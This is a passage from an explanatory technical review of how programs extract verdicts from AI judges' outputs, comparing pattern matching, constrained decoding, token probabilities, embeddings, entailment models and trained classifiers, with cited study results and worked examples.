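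The same problem can arise with "safe" and "unsafe", or "valid" and "invalid". Gupta and colleagues avoided it by testing for UNSAFE first. The last-mention pattern in *SLMJury* skips any "correct" that directly follows the letters "in".

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a similar bug. The study reads a judge's verdict from the probabilities of the tokens that stand for yes and no, which requires a list of those tokens. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, a naive rule that accepts anything starting with "no" matches 765 tokens, including "not" and "November". Running both this rule and exact matching showed that the error would have been harmless in this case. Switching between them changed the results by at most about 0.001 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, presumably because a judge about to write yes or no gives "November" almost no probability.

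### One set of answers, three scores

Verma's experiment, whose range of scores appeared earlier, isolates the effect of the extraction rule better than most. He ran Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, then scored the same output with three rules that each looked for the final number in a different way.

| Rule | Answers scored as correct | Accuracy |
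|---|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign near the end; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule scored 33 fewer answers as correct than the last-number rule, because some replies continued past the marker or gave the final value later. The phrase rule scored 472 fewer, because its patterns often matched a step in the middle of the working and recorded an intermediate result as the answer. This rule falls back on the last number when its other patterns find nothing, so adding patterns ahead of a decent fallback does not necessarily make a rule safer.

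Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the experiment does not show which rule is most accurate. It may not be the rule that gives the highest score, because a rule can pick up the right number by luck. Verma recommends checking any extractor against a hand-labelled sample that includes awkward cases, such as replies with several candidate answers.

These are answers to maths problems, but the same mechanism applies to judges. A rationale may contain "correct" several times, just as a worked solution contains many numbers, and the rule has to pick one. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. Misreading a number nearly always gives a wrong answer, which mostly lowers accuracy, whereas misreading a verdict usually gives the opposite label, so errors can run in both directions and partly cancel. And when a judge writes a clear verdict line, the program has little to choose between.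 For such judges, the tiny median change that Cichoń and Dmitruk found is a better guide than the 36-point spread here.

### Negated, quoted and self-correcting sentences

The table below applies the cascade from *SLMJury*, as its appendix describes it, to six invented outputs.

| Judge's output | Pattern that matches | Label | What the judge meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot call this answer correct. | Last mention | Correct | Incorrect |
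| The student says every step is correct, but the sum is wrong. | Last mention | Correct | Incorrect |
| The student got this wrong. The correct answer is 42. | Last mention | Correct | Incorrect |
| Verdict: correct. Wait, step 3 divides by zero. Verdict: incorrect. | Labelled | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| **CORRECT**. Wait, step 3 divides by zero. Verdict: incorrect. | Bold | Correct | Incorrect |
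| I must end with `\boxed{CORRECT}` or `\boxed{INCORRECT}`. First, I check (the output breaks off here) | Boxed | Incorrect | No verdict yet |

The last-mention pattern turns all three rejections into passes. This probably reflects a real bias, not just the choice of examples. A judge often mentions the correct answer when it rejects a wrong one, but is unlikely to write "incorrect" when it accepts an answer. If many labels come from this pattern, the pass rate is likely to be too high.

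The two outputs with "Wait" differ only in how the judge wrote its first verdict. When both verdicts have the same form, taking the last match gives the right label. When only the first is in bold, the cascade stops there and misses the correction, because it tries the patterns in order and looks for the last match only within each pattern.

In the bottom row, the judge only repeats its instructions, but the cascade records "Incorrect" with high confidence. A long prompt combined with a tight token limit could produce many such outputs. A parser that rejects conflicting verdicts would catch them, but it would also reject the legitimate self-correction in the fourth row.

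Aamir and Bin Adil measured the effect of such sentences, again with task answers. If the accepted answer to a trivia question is "Mars", a simple text search marks the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct. When they replaced this kind of search with a judge that looked for the final answer, 134 of 772 labels changed for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. The search had understated the rate at which the models gave in to the user by about 18 and 24 percentage points. Replies to a user's objection contain unusually many retractions, so searching most judges' rationales should cause fewer errors.

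A programmer can add patterns for phrases such as "not correct" and "cannot call this correct", but there will always be other phrasings that the patterns miss. This is one reason researchers have built trained extractors such as xFinder.

### Cheap checks

Aamir and Bin Adil recommend checking the label counts for impossible values, such as a zero for an outcome that certainly occurs, before trusting any label. This takes seconds and catches gross failures like theirs, but it would have missed the misread Grok ratings, which were only about 1% of the total. Marks and Vollberg also checked for ratings outside the permitted range, which could have flagged at most 11 of the 25 misread ratings. The other 14 were wrong but looked plausible.

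The program should also record which pattern produced each label, as Marks and Vollberg did for most of the choices their models made between gambles. Researchers can then calculate how much a weak pattern could distort the results. If 950 of 1,000 labels come from a boxed verdict and 50 from the last mention, misread last mentions can shift the pass rate by at most five percentage points. Researchers can also compare the patterns. If 60% of boxed verdicts are passes but 95% of last mentions are, someone should read the last mentions to check whether the program misread them.

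Keeping the complete outputs makes mistakes repairable. Marks and Vollberg found the Grok errors by comparing the recorded values with the original text for about 93,000 stored ratings and 96,000 stored choices. They corrected the 25 ratings without querying the model again. An audit like this needs a different rule or a human reader, because rerunning the same rule only reproduces its mistakes. It can also cover only stored outputs. The study did not keep replies from which its program extracted nothing, so nobody can now check whether some of them contained a readable answer.

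Every bug found this way can become a *regression test*, a stored example with a known label that the program must still get right after each change. *Auditing the Judge* uses one to protect its list of yes and no tokens. It also recomputes every stored probability and compares it with the original, which exposed an out-of-date data file that had passed the version checks. For a verdict parser, the six outputs in the table above would make a reasonable first set of tests, once the researchers have decided how to label the unfinished one.

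## Fixed output formats and token probabilities

A pattern search has to handle whatever the judge writes. Developers can avoid this by restricting the output format so that the verdict always appears in a known place, or by reading the label from the probabilities that the model assigns to its first output token.

### Asking for a format

The simplest restriction is an instruction in the prompt. Biskupski and Kleber tried four such instructions on their 37 models before they measured anything else:

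1. Explain, then put the verdict at the end.
2. Put the verdict in double square brackets, anywhere in the reply.
3. Include a JSON object (a standard notation for named fields that programs can read) somewhere in the reply.
4. Reply with a JSON object and nothing else.

Biskupski and Kleber used 15 inoffensive items, so that no model would refuse, and checked only the format. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters handled the brackets and the embedded JSON reliably. Putting the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results, and only a few models consistently returned pure JSON. Biskupski and Kleber chose embedded JSON and dropped the seven models that produced it in fewer than 90% of replies.

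Fifteen easy items are a small test, and compliance depended on the task. On the full datasets, most of the 12 finalists formatted about 99% of their outputs correctly. But on the jailbreak items, which contain two question-and-answer pairs each, a step-by-step prompt cut that share to between 74% and 85% for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B and a few others sometimes refused to judge harmful content and so produced no JSON. Anyone relying on a requested format should measure compliance on the real items.

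### Masking disallowed tokens

*Constrained decoding* enforces the format instead of requesting it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that repeats for each token. A program first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. The model computes its probabilities as usual, the program applies a *mask* that sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the model picks from the tokens that remain. The developer defines a valid output in a *schema*, which lists the fields and the values each may take. If the verdict field allows only "pass" and "fail", the judge can't write "somewhat" there.

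The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so the program divides each of them by their total. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token sₜ as

P_C(sₜ | x, R, s₍<t₎) = P(sₜ | x, R, s₍<t₎) / Zₜ

where x is the prompt, R is the reasoning the model has already written, s₍<t₎ is the answer so far, and Zₜ is the total probability of all tokens allowed at step t. Disallowed tokens get zero.

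An answer of several tokens has one such division per token, so its overall probability becomes

P_C(Y | x, R) = P(Y | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z can exceed 1, so masking never lowers the probability of an allowed answer, whether or not it is correct. This assumes that at least one allowed token has some probability at every step, and that the prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask. The result also holds when the model always picks its most likely token, because if that token is allowed, it is still the most likely after masking.

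The proof is less reassuring for judges, because masking can turn abstentions into wrong labels as well as right ones. Suppose a judge gives 0.4 to the right label, 0.3 to the wrong one and 0.3 to "cannot tell", and the schema allows only the first two. Z is 0.7, so the right label rises to 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57 and the wrong one to 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. Accuracy goes up by 17 points, but wrong labels go up by 13. Among outputs with a label, 57% were right before masking too, so the mask has only replaced "cannot tell" with guesses in the same proportion. This is an improvement if an abstention scores zero, as in a maths test, but a monitor's "cannot tell" might be the output that most deserves a human's attention.

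With labels longer than one token, masking can even change which label is more likely. Take a schema that allows "safe" and "not safe", and a judge with these (invented) probabilities:

| Output | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| not sure | 0.54 | 0 |
| not safe | 0.06 | 0.60 |

At the first token, "safe" and "not" are both allowed, so the mask changes nothing. Once the judge has written "not", the only allowed continuation is "safe", so the full 0.60 probability of "not" goes to "not safe". The probability of "safe" has not fallen, as the proof requires, but the judge now writes "not safe" more often than "safe", even though "safe" was nearly seven times as likely without the mask. Single-token labels avoid this problem.

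### Does masking make answers worse?

Many developers believe that enforcing an output format harms reasoning, largely because of *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024), which found that models reasoned worse inside a JSON schema than in free text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites that study and two others for losses of 10% to 30% under hard constraints. However, comparing free text with enforced JSON changes the prompt, the format of the reasoning and the token mask all at once. Later experiments tested asking for JSON separately from enforcing it, and produced conflicting results about which one harms reasoning.

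*The Format Tax* (2026) attributes the loss of accuracy mainly to the request for a structured format. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.3% when the prompt asked for the format, and only slightly further, to 55.7%, when a mask enforced it. Verma attributes the loss to the mask. He ran three models five times each on 200 GSM8K problems, and enforcement lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. (His first attempt wrongly gave Qwen3-8B 27.2% in free text because he had left its thinking mode on, and the token limit cut off most replies before the answer.) Nguyen and colleagues used eleven open models, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. With the same prompt and requested format, masking matched or raised accuracy in all their comparisons on GSM8K and on letter puzzles. Geng and colleagues also report gains, of up to 4%.

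| Experiment | Model | Free-text working | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Format Tax* | Several | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b (noisier) | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% |

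The proof applies only when the reasoning is fixed, which explains part of the conflict. Verma had switched thinking mode off, so any reasoning had to fit inside the JSON, where the mask could alter it as well as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues analyse that case separately and conclude that a constraint could help or hurt, since it may exclude bad lines of reasoning or good ones. A 25-point loss is therefore compatible with the proof.

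That can't be the full explanation, though. Nguyen and colleagues also made models reason inside a JSON field, and there the mask raised the score of Llama 3 8B by about 30 points. Most of that gain came from their parser. Without the mask, they counted a reply as a failure if the model wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence (the marks that chatbots put around code) or wrote free text before it. Only 58.7% of the unmasked replies from Llama 3 8B passed. About 72% of those were correct, which is almost exactly its score with the mask. For Qwen3-8B, 62.6% passed and about 91% of those were correct, which again matches its score with the mask. So the mask fixed the format but doesn't seem to have changed how well the models did the maths.

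Nguyen and colleagues defend the strict parser by arguing that neither kind of reply follows the prompt's format. That argument is fair in a test of the theorem, which assumes that every acceptable answer fits the schema. But stripping off a code fence takes one line of code, so a developer with a tolerant parser should expect a gain much smaller than 30 points.

This leaves Verma's result for Llama unexplained. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema can force those steps into field names, quoted strings and brackets designed for software, so the model gives a wrong answer in a valid format. This would fit Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen3-8B is about the same size and lost almost no accuracy. The two experiments also used different versions of Llama and different masking software. Verma advises comparing masked and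 unmasked accuracy on the exact model one plans to use, and the other experiments give no reason to skip that comparison.

It is safer to let the model reason in free text and mask only the answer, which comes close to meeting the proof's condition. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' puzzles, models had to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first, with masking in both cases. Most other models gained less, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside the JSON (79.6% against 76.4%).

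These tasks all require intermediate steps, whereas a judge's verdict field holds one word. In the closest test, a small one, Nguyen and colleagues had four models classify film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by 0.2 points for one model and not at all for the others. When they banned the two words and allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. A schema should therefore use the same label words as the prompt.

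### Schemas for judges

The clearest result on judges comes from *Pinned and Still Unstable*, where a generation bug left about 24% of the verdicts from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, unreadable. The judge had a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, the smallest the model accepts. With so small a budget, it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the output limit of 4,096 tokens without giving a verdict. After the study switched to a schema with two fields, an explanation followed by a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie", unreadable verdicts fell to about 0%. In the main experiment, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid.

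It is slightly odd that the schema worked, because repeated text is valid inside the explanation field and a looping judge should still have hit the limit. The paper suggests that the schema somehow also steered the model away from loops, and that a normal reasoning budget would probably have solved the problem too. The result is good evidence that a schema can fix a badly configured judge, but weaker evidence for the paper's recommendation that all judges should use one.

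A readable verdict can also be unstable or wrong. Even with the schema, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on identical inputs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons. Verma found something similar when models had to call software functions. A schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B already formatted every call properly, and the schema did not improve its accuracy.

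The model fills in the fields in order, so their order matters as it does in free text. If the verdict comes first, the model chooses it under the mask before writing any reasons. *Pinned and Still Unstable* kept the explanation first to avoid this. Biskupski and Kleber got slightly worse results with the verdict first, which supports that choice.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), however, found some support for putting the verdict before the critique. Across eight settings, this order gave the highest accuracy in five and made verdict and critique more consistent with each other in seven. The consistency is unsurprising, since a judge that writes its critique afterwards can simply defend its verdict. The accuracy is harder to explain. Perhaps some of the judges were too weak to benefit from their own critiques, as one had only 3 billion parameters. Explanation first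 is still the better default when a judge has to check something step by step, but both orders are worth testing on open-ended tasks. The order should matter less for a reasoning model, which does its reasoning before it writes the JSON.

A schema can also include "cannot tell" as an allowed value, which prevents the forced guesses described above. Whether this helps depends on the judge. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMDB*, asked 30 models to check claims against large databases, and a third of the test claims were impossible to settle. GPT-4o mini recognised only 11% of those. Qwen3 1.7B labelled 98% of them "not enough info", but it gave the same label to almost everything else and identified just 6% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. Before adding such a label, developers should check on known cases that the judge uses it sensibly. (Items for which two labels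 are both reasonable are a separate problem.)

### Reading the first token

Token probabilities can give a label without a written verdict. The prompt ends where the verdict belongs, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program looks up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each label, adds those for variants of the same label, and divides each label's sum by the total for all labels. This needs only one step of computation and shows how strongly the judge leans towards each label.

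Normalising uses the same division as masking, so it can also hide how much probability the judge gave to words that aren't labels. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.54 to "yes", 0.06 to "no" and the remaining 0.40 to words such as "The" that would open a sentence. After normalising, "yes" has 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. That looks like a confident verdict, although the judge had a 40% chance of starting with something other than a verdict. Commercial services may also report only some of the probabilities. OpenAI's interface, for example, returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so a label outside the top 20 has no recorded probability.

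A model's most likely first token can be a poor match for the answer it goes on to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the most likely first-token option with the option in the written answer. On opinion questions, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B, but only 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but far from all. On factual questions, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens. The wording of the prompt could also skew the first token. When an example in the prompt ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread.

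*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found mismatches of 10.2% to 56.8% on factual questions. Where the mismatch was high, the written answers were more robust than the first-token answers to typos and shuffled options. Part of the problem was that Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:", so its choice came two tokens later. Reading the third token instead helped a little, but the written answers were still more robust.

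These models are long out of date, and newer ones follow instructions much better, but the problem remains. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested five small judges on pairs of answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini failed to start with a verdict token on fewer than 3% of pairs, but three Qwen3 judges failed on 12% to 49%. Reading a verdict from the first token anyway mostly picked whichever answer came first. Across the 924 pairs where a judge had failed, swapping the order of the two answers changed which answer won 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to write first.

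Yet in seven of ten conditions the judge's accuracy changed by less than one point. This can happen because a reading that always favours the first answer is right in one of the two orders, so it scores 50%, and a judge may not do much better than that on pairs where it hesitates. Someone who only wants to know which model wins more often may therefore never notice the problem, but someone measuring whether the judge favours the first answer would get a badly wrong result. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge leads with a verdict token, which takes one step of computation per pair and no human labels.

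Even a judge that starts with a verdict can reach a different one after reasoning. Depending on the judge, the opening letter differed from the final one on up to 5.5% of pairs. A schema with the verdict field first would record the opening letter.

Masking an entire short answer may work better than reading one token. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a fixed response from ten open models, which had to predict how particular people had answered political surveys. Choosing an option inside a masked JSON field clearly beat the first-token reading on all three sets of questions about voting, but not on a set about social change. It was also much less sensitive to the wording and order of the options. Among the largest models, agreement across four versions of the option list was 0.74 for the masked field and 0.27 for the first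 token, on a kappa-type score. Having the model start with "My answer is" before reading the probabilities raised agreement only to 0.32. Predicting a person's vote differs a lot from judging an answer, so the ranking may not fully carry over to judges, but Villuri and colleagues also found first-token readings unstable in judges.

### Mode or mean?

When a judge gives scores, its token probabilities can be reduced to one number in two ways. The *mode* is the most likely score, which is what the judge would write if it always picked its top token. The *mean* weights each score k by its normalised probability p(k):

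mean = Σ k × p(k)

Suppose a judge rates two answers separately from 1 to 5, with these invented probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.10 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.30 |

For answer A, the mean is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.10. Both answers have a mode of 4, but A is clearly better by the mean, because most of the remaining probability is above 4 for A and below 4 for B.

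*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on four judges, using pairs of answers for which people had picked the better one. The judges scored each answer separately, scored both together, or picked the better one without scoring. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

Nearly all of the benefit of using the mean score instead of the mode seems to come from breaking ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi counted a tie as half a point. When GPT-4o scored answers separately on a nine-point scale, the mode produced ties on 17% of pairs in one benchmark, and the mean picked the right winner in 72% of those. Raising accuracy on the tied pairs from 50% to 72% would add 0.17 × 22 ≈ 3.7 percentage points overall, and the observed gain was 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 0.35 × 19 ≈ 6.7, and the observed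 gain was 7.1.

The mean is less useful for labelling when the record needs a whole-number score, because rounding restores most of the ties. In the same test, GPT-4o scored 84.0% with the mode, 88.0% with the mean and 85.2% with the rounded mean. The mean also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and it can hide a split between scores. If a judge's probability is divided evenly between 1 and 5, the mean is 3, a score the judge would never have given. Labels with no order, such as "refusal" or "off topic", have no mean.

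Asking judges to reason before scoring removes much of the mean's advantage over the mode. When the judges wrote a brief explanation first, their probabilities bunched around a single score. For GPT-4o, scoring answers separately, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B in the same setting, explaining first lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 69.6% with the mode, and from 79.3% to 72.7% with the mean. Across the two scoring methods, judges that used the mean did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But when judges named the winner instead of giving scores, the smaller ones often needed to reason first. Without reasoning, Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark.

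A little probability theory explains the bunching. A judge that reasons first could write many different explanations R, and its overall probability for score k is an average over all of them:

P(k | x) = Σ P(R | x) × P(k | x, R), summed over every possible R

A program that reads the probabilities after one explanation gets only P(k | x, R), the probability of each score k given the input x and that explanation R. If the explanation ends with "so this deserves a 4", nearly all the probability will be on 4, even if the judge might easily have argued for a 3. The final token's probabilities therefore don't reflect the uncertainty about which explanation the judge would write. Running the judge several times with some randomness and averaging the results accounts for this uncertainty, but each extra run takes as much compute as the first.

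## Comparing rationales with label descriptions: embeddings, entailment models and trained classifiers

When a judge's output has no verdict line to search for and no single token to read, an extraction rule can still compare the whole rationale with a description of each label and record the best match. The models that do this are usually small, and they produce a few numbers rather than text, so they cost far less to run than a reader model.

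### The nearest label

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which acts as the coordinates of an arrow in space. Training pushes texts with similar meanings towards arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length of the arrow u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the two arrows point the same way.

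The nearest-label rule embeds the rationale r and a description dₖ of each label k, then records

label = the k with the highest cos(E(r), E(dₖ))

where E is the embedding model. If the best label beats the runner-up by less than a chosen margin, the rule abstains and the output counts as unreadable.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose a rationale has the embedding (2, 1, 2), "the solution passes" has (1, 2, 2) and "the solution fails" has (2, −1, 2). Each vector has length 3, so the cosine is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.89 for "passes" and (4 − 1 + 4) / 9 = 0.78 for "fails". The gap is 0.11, so the rule records a pass if the margin is 0.05 and abstains if it is 0.15. The right margin depends on the embedding model, so researchers have to set it using a sample of rationales that people have labelled.

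### Opposites that look alike

Embeddings capture what a text is about much better than whether the text affirms or denies it. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, had language models pull facts out of medical reports and needed a way to compare free-text answers with reference answers. They tried three embedding models on pairs of phrases:

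| Pair | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | embeddinggemma-300m-medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Liver metastases / Metastatic lesion in liver | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

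All three models placed the two contradictory statements about a tumour closer together than two names for a heart attack. Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model because it handled abbreviations and translations best, although it was the worst of the three on negation. They advise using rule-based categories wherever negation, uncertainty or conditions matter.

These few pairs are illustrations, not a benchmark, and a high similarity between opposites doesn't by itself make the nearest-label rule fail. The text "no evidence of tumour" would score 1.00 against its own description and 0.96 against the opposite, so the rule would label it correctly. But a judge writes a paragraph, and ordinary differences in wording could easily shift the scores by more than 0.04. Pairwise verdicts are probably even harder to separate, since "Response A is better than Response B" and its reverse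 contain exactly the same words.

*PRIMEAPE* collected written reasons from people and from AI judges for the same comparisons, embedded both, and measured their similarity. When judges explained several criteria in one reply, similarity averaged 0.62 where the judge's verdict matched the person's and 0.54 where it didn't. With averages only 0.08 apart, the two sets of scores may overlap a lot. Embeddings are likely to work better for labels that differ in subject, such as "factual error", "refusal" and "formatting fault", than for opposite verdicts on one question.

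Small models other than embedding models also struggle with negation. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) fine-tuned BERT-large, an older model that reads text but does not write it, on questions about passages containing negation. It answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, but got every question right in only 2.2% of the groups of contrasting versions of the same passage. Tan and Blanco also trained the model to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Training on words with negative prefixes or suffixes, such as "unable", raised the two figures to 50.1% and 6.7%, while training on words such as "not" helped less. The gains are small, but they are relevant here because judges use many words with negative prefixes, such as "unsafe", "incorrect" and "unsupported".

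Tan and Blanco also report that such models score above 99% on several negation test sets after training on matching examples. Small models can evidently learn negation within a narrow task, but an off-the-shelf model may not have learned it.

### Asking whether the rationale implies a verdict

An *entailment model* takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To extract a label, a rule uses the rationale as the premise and turns each label into a hypothesis, such as "the judge prefers A". It then records the label whose hypothesis has the highest probability of entailment. Because the model processes both texts together, it can use a "not" or the order of A and B in a way that two separately computed embeddings can't.

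*PRIMEAPE* has the most thorough test of this on AI judges. It covers 2,205 pairs of responses in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, people chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve AI judges did the same. The researchers then gave every written reason to a multilingual entailment model with three hypotheses, always in English: "Response A is better than Response B", the reverse, and a statement that the two are equally good.

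They first checked whether the model could recover people's choices from people's own reasons.

| Language | Choices recovered | Recovered when the person chose B | Top probability at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 88.0% | 75.9% | 34.4% |
| English | 86.9% | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| Urdu | 85.0% | 85.9% | 38.1% |
| Spanish | 83.7% | 66.1% | 35.3% |
| Hindi | 82.1% | 68.3% | 56.8% |
| Norwegian | 80.6% | 71.8% | 36.6% |
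| Yoruba | 56.0% | 27.1% | 33.0% |

The model recovered 81% to 88% of choices in six languages, a decent result without training on this task. In Yoruba it often couldn't tell A from B. It labelled thirteen Yoruba reasons as A even though they described B as best in every respect. It also chose A for all 57 reasons stating that neither response contained anything harmful, which should have been labelled as ties. The researchers left Yoruba out of their averages. Without human labels for comparison, they would have had no obvious sign of these errors, because the model still produced a full set of Yoruba verdicts.

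The last column shows that in every language but Hindi, the winning hypothesis had a probability below 0.5 for most of the reasons. The rule has no margin and never abstains, so in these cases it picks the highest of three low probabilities.

### How well it reads judges

The model's ability to recover people's choices from the reasons they gave doesn't show that it can read AI judges' rationales, so the researchers ran a blind coding test much like the one content analysts would recommend. In English, Norwegian and Urdu, two annotators per language, all from the research team, read rationales without seeing the instruction or the responses and recorded each verdict as A, B, tie or "can't tell". They labelled 390 judge rationales in total, and both annotators in a language labelled 45 of them.

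The two annotators agreed with each other on 92% of the shared rationales, with a kappa of 0.88. They agreed with the entailment model on only 72% of the 390 rationales, with a kappa of 0.58. The rationales were therefore clear enough for people, and the model's errors account for most of the disagreement. The annotators also recovered the right choice from 99% of the 75 human-written reasons mixed in as a control.

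The 109 mismatches between the annotators and the model break down as follows:

- In 40, the model chose a tie where the annotator had read a preference for A or B.
- In 30, it swapped A and B.
- In another 30, the annotator couldn't tell, but the model had to give a verdict anyway.
- The remaining nine were of other kinds.

Leaving out the rationales that the annotators couldn't read raises agreement only to 78% (281 of 360).

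Abstaining when the model is unsure would make the remaining labels more accurate. The model agreed with the annotators 84% of the time when its top probability was at least 0.5, and 61% of the time when it was lower. But only 44% of all the judge rationales in the six languages reach 0.5, so a rule with that cut-off would leave more than half of them unlabelled and still get about one in six of the rest wrong.

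Agreement also varied between judges, from 54% for Qwen3-32B to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though each judge had only 24 to 39 rationales. A ranking of judges based on these labels would partly reflect how well the entailment model can classify each judge's rationales.

None of this affected the main results of *PRIMEAPE*, which are based on the verdicts its parser found. When the judges also had to explain themselves, the parser found about 92% of the expected verdicts. The researchers used the entailment model to check whether the rationales supported those verdicts.

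### Why a supported verdict can still be wrong

In one English comparison, a human annotator and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged two answers about the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini preferred B because A listed general benefits of online software, such as automatic updates, that would not set one tool apart from its competitors. The entailment model gave "B is better" a probability of 0.99. Gemini's rationale plainly supports its verdict, but the verdict still counts as wrong in the benchmark.

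Entailment tests a relation between two pieces of the judge's own text. A judge can misunderstand the task, miss an error or weigh the merits differently, and still argue coherently for its conclusion. When the judges' verdicts disagreed with the human choice, annotators who read only the rationale recovered the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human choice 2% of the time.

The term "wrong" is also debatable here. One person made each choice and another reviewed it, so the researchers could not measure how often two people would have chosen differently. In the survey-tool example, the judge's argument is arguably better.

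The entailment model also made the rationales for wrong verdicts look less coherent than those for right ones. In the sample that people checked, it recovered the judge's verdict from 79% of the rationales when the verdict was right and 70% when it was wrong. Human annotators recovered it from 85% and 87% respectively, so the gap seems to come from the extraction rule and not from the judges.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted every sentence with words such as "better", "equally" or "tie" and ran the model again. Recovery of the judges' verdicts fell from 70.7% to 64.3%, so the remaining reasoning usually still indicated the verdict. But in the survey-tool example, all three hypotheses then had probabilities near zero, and the rule recorded A, the opposite of what the judge had written. Requiring even a very low minimum probability would have prevented that label.

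### Training a classifier on labelled outputs

If general-purpose models misread judges, an alternative is to train a model to read them. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) did this for a related problem in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*. Their task was to identify which option a language model chose when it answered a multiple-choice question in free text.

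Their classifier takes the response together with one answer option and estimates the probability that the two match. It repeats this for every option and picks the most probable, so the same classifier can handle any number of options. For refusals and ambiguous answers, Stroligo and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds "none" as an extra option with its own training examples. The other looks at how evenly the probability is spread over the options, using the entropy

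H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

which is high when no option stands out. If H exceeds a threshold, the classifier records "none".

The training data came from 67 sentence templates, which were filled with the answer options of one psychological questionnaire and then paraphrased by a language model. Adding non-matching pairs and "none" cases brought the total to about 44,000 examples. The classifiers were tested on real responses to that questionnaire, to school science questions and to a harder mixed set of questions with two to ten options.

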